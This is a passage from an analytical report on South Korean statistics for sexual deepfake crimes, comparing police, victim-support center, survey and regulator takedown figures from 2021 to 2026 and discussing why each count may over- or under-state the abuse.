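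The amendment can raise the police figures because it made it a crime to create fakes for one's own use, or to knowingly keep or watch a copy. One victim can therefore lead to many more suspects than before. But the new law can't have caused the 2024 surge, because 921 of that year's roughly 1,200 reports had arrived by 14 October, two days before it took effect. It matters much more for the 1,553 offenses in the crackdown that followed, all of which the police counted under the new rules. The Korea Herald reported that officials named the amendment and better AI tools as reasons for the rise in arrests.

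The bill that Jung describes may cause a third break. It would extend the law to sexual AI images of fictional people who could pass for real. A court in Goyang had acquitted a man who shared AI-generated nudes, because the evidence did not establish that they showed anyone real. If the bill passes and the police put the new offense in the false-video column, that column will include crimes with no identifiable victim whom the Center could count.

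### Who the police catch

The number of suspects depends on both how many offenders there are and how many the police can identify. Investigators set up cooperation with Telegram in October 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. In the crackdown that ended in October 2025, they solved 1,462 of the 1,827 deepfake cases, or 80%. Foreign platforms still answered only 58% of police requests for data, according to figures in Jung's report on the Seoul forum.

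| Period | Deepfake suspects caught | Teenagers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 51 | 65.4% |
| 2022 | 85 | 52 | 61.2% |
| 2023 | 120 | 91 | 75.8% |
| 1 January to 25 October 2024 | 506 | 411 | 81.2% |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 | 669 | 69.5% |
| 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 | 1,438 | 895 | 61.8% |

The last three periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. The widely quoted finding that four in five deepfake offenders are teenagers comes from 2024 and no longer holds. The number of teenagers caught has kept growing, but the number of adults has grown faster. Perhaps the police found schoolchildren first, because victims could often name a classmate, and needed longer to trace strangers on Telegram. The new crime of possession may also lead police to catch more adults.

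Jung reports that 1,761 of the 3,557 people caught for all cybersexual violence were teenagers, "or 47.6 percent", but 1,761 is 49.5% of 3,557. The 47.6% figure probably comes from the police, since Financial News also gives it, with shares for all age groups that add up to 100%. A 47.6% share would mean about 3,700 suspects. The last row of the table has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, since 895 is 62.2% of 1,438 and 61.8% of about 1,448. The police may have calculated the age shares from a slightly larger group than the people they counted as caught. "Nearly half" is accurate either way, and 서울신문's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사* (2026) reported that the teenage share was 46.9% in the first six months of the next crackdown.

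### Suspects reported as cases

Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, wrote that deepfake crime increased "from 52 cases in 2022 to 548 in 2024", but these figures count teenage suspects, not cases. The police caught 52 teenage suspects in 2022, when there were 160 reports and 170 recorded false-video offenses. The 548 is close to the 550 offenses recorded in 2024, but Yoon adds that the 556 teenagers accused in the first eight months of 2025 already exceeded the total for all of 2024, which makes sense only if the 548 are teenagers too. The number of teenage suspects therefore rose about tenfold from 2022 to 2024, while reports rose about sevenfold and recorded offenses about threefold.

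The Daum article makes a similar mistake. It calls the 120 suspects of 2023 "punished" and presents the teenage share of suspects as a share of convictions, although many of these cases could not yet have reached a verdict. It also gives the year of the 156 reports as 2022 instead of 2021.

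## Who is missing from the counts, and what other measures show

The Center and the police can count only the victims whose cases reach them. Many cases never do, and the figures can rise or fall because more or fewer people come forward, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Population surveys and the media regulator's takedown count offer some check, because neither depends on victims asking for help.

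### Why victims stay uncounted

People who don't know about a fake can't report it. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, 2026) describes a woman whose social media photographs were turned into sexual images and shared in a Telegram room. She found out only because a friend recognized her. If nobody had told her, she would be missing from every count of victims.

Other victims know about the fakes but don't report them. In the government's 2025 survey on sexual violence, 2.8% of female victims and 0.7% of male victims had gone to the police (Jung, 2026, *Digital sex crimes by intimate partners increase, report finds*). Among the women, 16% recalled hearing that talking about it wouldn't help them, and 12.6% recalled hearing that they had given "room" for the crime. These figures cover everything from harassment to rape, so the reporting rate for fakes may be quite different.

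Teenagers may be especially reluctant to tell anyone. In another government survey, 201 of 4,203 middle and high school students had experienced sexual solicitation online, and 62.9% of those victims had told nobody, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Teen Victims of Online Sexual Exploitation "Told No One"*. Solicitation is a different kind of abuse, but these students are in the age group that accounts for almost half of the Center's synthesis/editing entries.

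백 and 박 add two reasons specific to fakes. Many Koreans thought a fake did less direct harm than a real recording or assault, which made victims slower to report one. Victims also expected little from the police, who in 2023 suspended 38.2% of their false-video investigations, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crime as a whole. Some gave up because they assumed the police would never find the offender.

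This last reason probably affects police reports more than the Center's count, since the Center can request deletion without knowing who made the pictures. It may also have weakened since the police began solving most deepfake cases. In that case, police reports would rise even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

### Celebrities

Security Hero, an American company, studied deepfake pornography online in 2023. 백 and 박 report that 53% of the victims it identified were South Korean and that 94% worked in entertainment. A singer's agency can hire lawyers and send its own deletion requests, so few celebrities probably need the Center's help.

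Celebrities can still make up much of the takedown count. The Asia Business Daily's *Creating and Selling Sexual Videos with Deepfake* (2023) describes a suspect on Jeju Island who made and sold more than 3,000 fake videos of celebrities. A case like this could give the regulator thousands of items to handle even if none of the victims became clients of the Center.

### Regional centers

Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, opened its own support center in February 2021. Incheon, Seoul and Busan had opened theirs by September 2022, and all four handle deletions themselves. Gyeonggi's center recorded 21 entries for fakes in 2021, 25 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 95 in 2024.

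It is unclear how many of these people also appear in the national figures. Gyeonggi has its own case system, and in December 2025 백 and 박 were still recommending a link between the regional and national deletion systems. Adding Gyeonggi's 95 people would raise the national count for 2024 by 7% if none of them also went to the Center. The true increase must be smaller, because Gyeonggi's category also includes unaltered photographs placed in sexual material.

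Police recorded 550 false-video offenses nationwide for 2024, about a third of them (180) in Gyeonggi, so most victims in the province who sought help presumably went to the national Center. The other three regional centers may leave gaps of a similar size in the count, which would lower the total but have little effect on its growth.

The expansion to 17 regional centers in 2025 could raise the national count if local offices refer more people to the Center for deletion work, or lower it if they help people who would otherwise have called the Center.

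### What can raise a count without more abuse

Complaints about deepfake sex crime on public platforms such as the government's e-People website rose from 35 in August 2023 to 213 in August 2024, according to *Complaints on deepfake sex crimes surge in South Korea* (Ahn, 2024). News coverage is the likely explanation. The complaints included calls for harsher penalties and better education, so many of the people who made them weren't victims, but the count is a fair measure of public attention.

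Ahn reports an average of 50 complaints a month from January to October 2024. Without August, the average falls to about 32, barely above the monthly average of 30 in 2023. This kind of attention therefore can't explain why police reports had already risen before August.

The alarm in August also prompted reports from people who were never counted as deepfake victims. Gyeonggi's response unit, which includes its support center, received 133 reports between 26 August and 27 September 2024, more than the 95 deepfake entries for the whole year. At least 38 of those reports must have been duplicates, been recorded in another category or led to no entry.

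At the same time, the Center made it easier to get help. Its deepfake team worked every day of the year and provided 18,523 services to its 1,807 clients, or about ten each.

The education ministry also asked schools for all cases since January 2024 and had found 196 victims by 27 August. By 6 September the total was 617 (588 students, 27 teachers and two other staff). More than two-thirds of these victims were identified in those ten days. Some of the fakes may have been new, but many victims had probably said nothing until their school asked.

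The schools referred 184 of their 434 reports for help with deletion. At the average number of victims per report, those 184 would cover about 260 people. They may not all have gone to the national Center, but they could account for a noticeable part of its 1,384 entries that year.

Referrals from investigators can also add victims in batches. Asia Economy reports that the Center deletes images in cases with five or more victims when investigating agencies request it. If the Center registers each victim, one investigation the size of the Seoul National University case would add 61 entries. The count would then depend partly on when police uncover large chat rooms.

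### Staff and budget

A staff shortage, by contrast, could hold the count down. In 2024 the Center's 16 deletion staff removed 300,237 items, almost 19,000 each. A parliamentary committee approved an extra 4.7 billion won for 2025, but the increase failed at the final budget stage. Asia Economy reported that the budget would instead fall from 3.4 billion won to 3.2 billion. Hwang and colleagues give a figure of about 4.4 billion for August 2025, so the government may have added money later, or the two figures may cover different costs.

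A backlog would probably delay deletions more than it lowered the victim count, because people become clients before deletion work starts. It could still lower the count if callers give up or if staff have less time to search for victims themselves. The staffing limit has since eased somewhat. The Straits Times reported that 23 people were working on deletion in July 2026. The additional staff may raise the 2026 count even if the number of fakes does not increase.

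### How many students say they are victims

The best evidence on uncounted victims is an online survey that the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice carried out for the education ministry from 5 to 27 November 2024. The 2,145 students surveyed were all in the first two years of middle or high school. 백 and 박 report that 2.8% said somebody had used their image in an illegal deepfake at least once.

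The 2.8% figure represents about 60 of the 2,145 students. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.028 × 0.972 / 2,145), or 0.7 percentage points, which gives a range of 2.1% to 3.5%. The uncertainty is larger if the institute sampled whole classes or if students who cared about the subject were more likely to answer.

A rate of 2.8% means 28,000 victims per million students, or 21,000 to 35,000 allowing for the margin of error, and South Korea has well over a million students in the grades surveyed. The Center recorded only 640 teenage entries for synthesis/editing in 2024.

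The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students could report something that had happened in any year. But the survey still implies at least ten times as many victims among students alone as the Center's 2,757 synthesis/editing entries for all ages from 2018 to 2024.

This figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. When few people have experienced something, a small rate of wrong answers can badly distort the result. If 1% of the students who had never been victims said yes by mistake or as a joke, they would account for 21 of the 60 yes answers. Some students may have counted a harmless face swap by a friend, and others may have suspected a fake without finding one.

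Suspicion is a serious problem here because the survey took place less than three months after the panic about schools, and 75% of the students said the incidents had made them anxious. Only 4.7%, or about 101 students, had ever seen a sexual deepfake of anyone, yet 60 reported being victims. That is a little odd, since a fake that spreads normally has many more viewers than victims. Some of the 60 had probably not seen the image they were reporting.

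A teachers' union survey found 517 people in schools who had either seen a fake of themselves or received related threats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'... Relevant Ministries Take Emergency Measures*. Only 16 teachers and 13 students had checked the material themselves. Someone who threatens to spread a fake may not have one, but the threat is still a crime and still does harm.

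The 2.8% figure could just as easily be too low, because students who don't know about a fake will answer no. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets* (Banerji, 2025) reports an American survey in which one in 17 people aged 13 to 20, or about 6%, said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, which suggests that 2.8% isn't absurdly high. But that survey also relied on self-reports, so the two could share the same errors.

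### The 2025 sexual violence survey

The government's survey on sexual violence is much larger, with 10,151 respondents, but it is of little use for counting deepfake victims. It covers only people aged 19 to 64, which leaves out most teenagers. Its results, published in June 2026, also group fabricated images with real ones made or shared without consent, and Jung gives no separate rate for fakes.

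The survey found that, among women who had experienced these offenses, the share naming a former partner as the offender rose from 13.8% in 2022 to 42.5% in 2025. A ministry official linked the increase to generative AI, which makes fakes easier to produce. However, former partners are the people most likely to have real intimate images, so the increase doesn't show that fakes became more common.

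The share of survey respondents who had ever experienced sexual abuse by phone or online fell from 9.8% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2025. A decline in abuse can't lower a lifetime rate that fast, because past victims remain victims and only a few age groups enter or leave the survey in three years. Differences in sampling, wording or memory must explain most of the drop. In surveys like this, such differences could also hide a real increase in deepfake abuse.

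### The takedown count

The media regulator's count involves no questions about anyone's experience. It measures sexual deepfakes that the regulator has dealt with:

| Period | Items | Items per day |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2020 | 473 | 2 |
| 2021 | 1,913 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 10 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 20 |
| 2024 | 23,107 | 63 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 43 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | 72 |

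백 and 박 give the figures up to 2024, and the rest come from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

An item is roughly one post at one address. When the regulator learns of a post, it first asks the website to delete it, as 김 and 안 explain. If the site doesn't act, a committee reviews the item and can issue a "correction request", such as an order to Korean internet providers to block a foreign page. The figures for earlier years match the number of correction requests almost exactly, although The Korea Herald describes the figures as videos received for review.

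If somebody posts one fake of Seo-yeon on ten websites, the regulator may count ten items, while the Center counts one victim. The regulator may never count a picture that a site deletes at the first request, so better cooperation from platforms could lower its number. The regulator set up a hotline with Telegram in 2024.

The number also depends on how closely the regulator monitors. In 2024 it monitored foreign social media intensively, and deepfakes rose from 10.7% to 24.5% of all its correction requests over digital sex crime. Requests over other material grew by only 19%. Either deepfakes spread much faster than other material, or the staff gave them more attention.

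The rise began before the scandal. The regulator had counted 3,046 items by August 2023. If that figure runs to the end of the month, another 4,141 followed in the rest of the year, and the daily rate rose from about 13 to 34. At the later rate, a full year would have brought about 12,400 items, and the 2024 total was less than double that.

At the rate of the first eight months, 2026 would end with about 26,000 items, a record. But 김 and 안 give 19,197 correction requests as of October, only about 1,800 more than the August figure. Unless the two figures cover slightly different things, the pace has slowed a lot since August, and the total may stay below that of 2024.

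### Growth rates side by side

Three of the main counts grew by almost the same factor in 2024:

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Growth | 2025 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis/editing entries at the Center | 423 | 1,384 | 3.3-fold | 1,616 | +17% |
| Recorded false-video offenses | 168 | 550 | 3.3-fold | | |
| Takedown count | 7,187 | 23,107 | 3.2-fold | 15,808 | −32% |
| Entries at Gyeonggi's center | 36 | 95 | 2.6-fold | | |
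| Police reports | 180 | about 1,200 | 6.7-fold | | |

One can read this agreement as corroboration, because the Center, the police and the regulator count different things and their figures have different weaknesses. Shame may keep a victim from calling the Center, for example, but the regulator can still find the post. If all three measures triple, the simplest explanation is that the abuse roughly tripled too.

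The figures from all three could also have risen together even if offenders had made hardly any more fakes than before. All three came under the same public pressure in August 2024, and the government's response set them all to work on deepfakes.

The three growth rates are close partly by chance. Police reports grew twice as fast as recorded offenses, many of which probably entered the statistics only in 2025. The takedown count would have less than doubled if the comparison started from late 2023.

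The 2025 figures are a better test because publicity had faded. The Center's and the regulator's figures show similar falls that year once the Center's continuing victims are excluded. Of the Center's 1,616 entries, 745 were new victims and 871 were continuing, according to 김 and 안. This official split replaces the estimate of 970 new victims, which was based on the Center's general figures. The Center probably had between 1,100 and 1,200 new deepfake victims in 2024, so the number fell by about a third or more in 2025, close to the 32% fall in the takedown count.

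A fall of this size suggests that publicity inflated the 2024 figures, although the crackdown may also have deterred some offenders. In 2025, the takedown count was still 2.2 times that of 2023, and the 745 new victims were more than double the roughly 300 of 2023. The scandal may have kept the 2025 counts high, since more people now know about the Center and the regulator has more practice in finding fakes. It less easily explains the increase in the first eight months of 2026, when the regulator handled 65% more items per day than in 2025.
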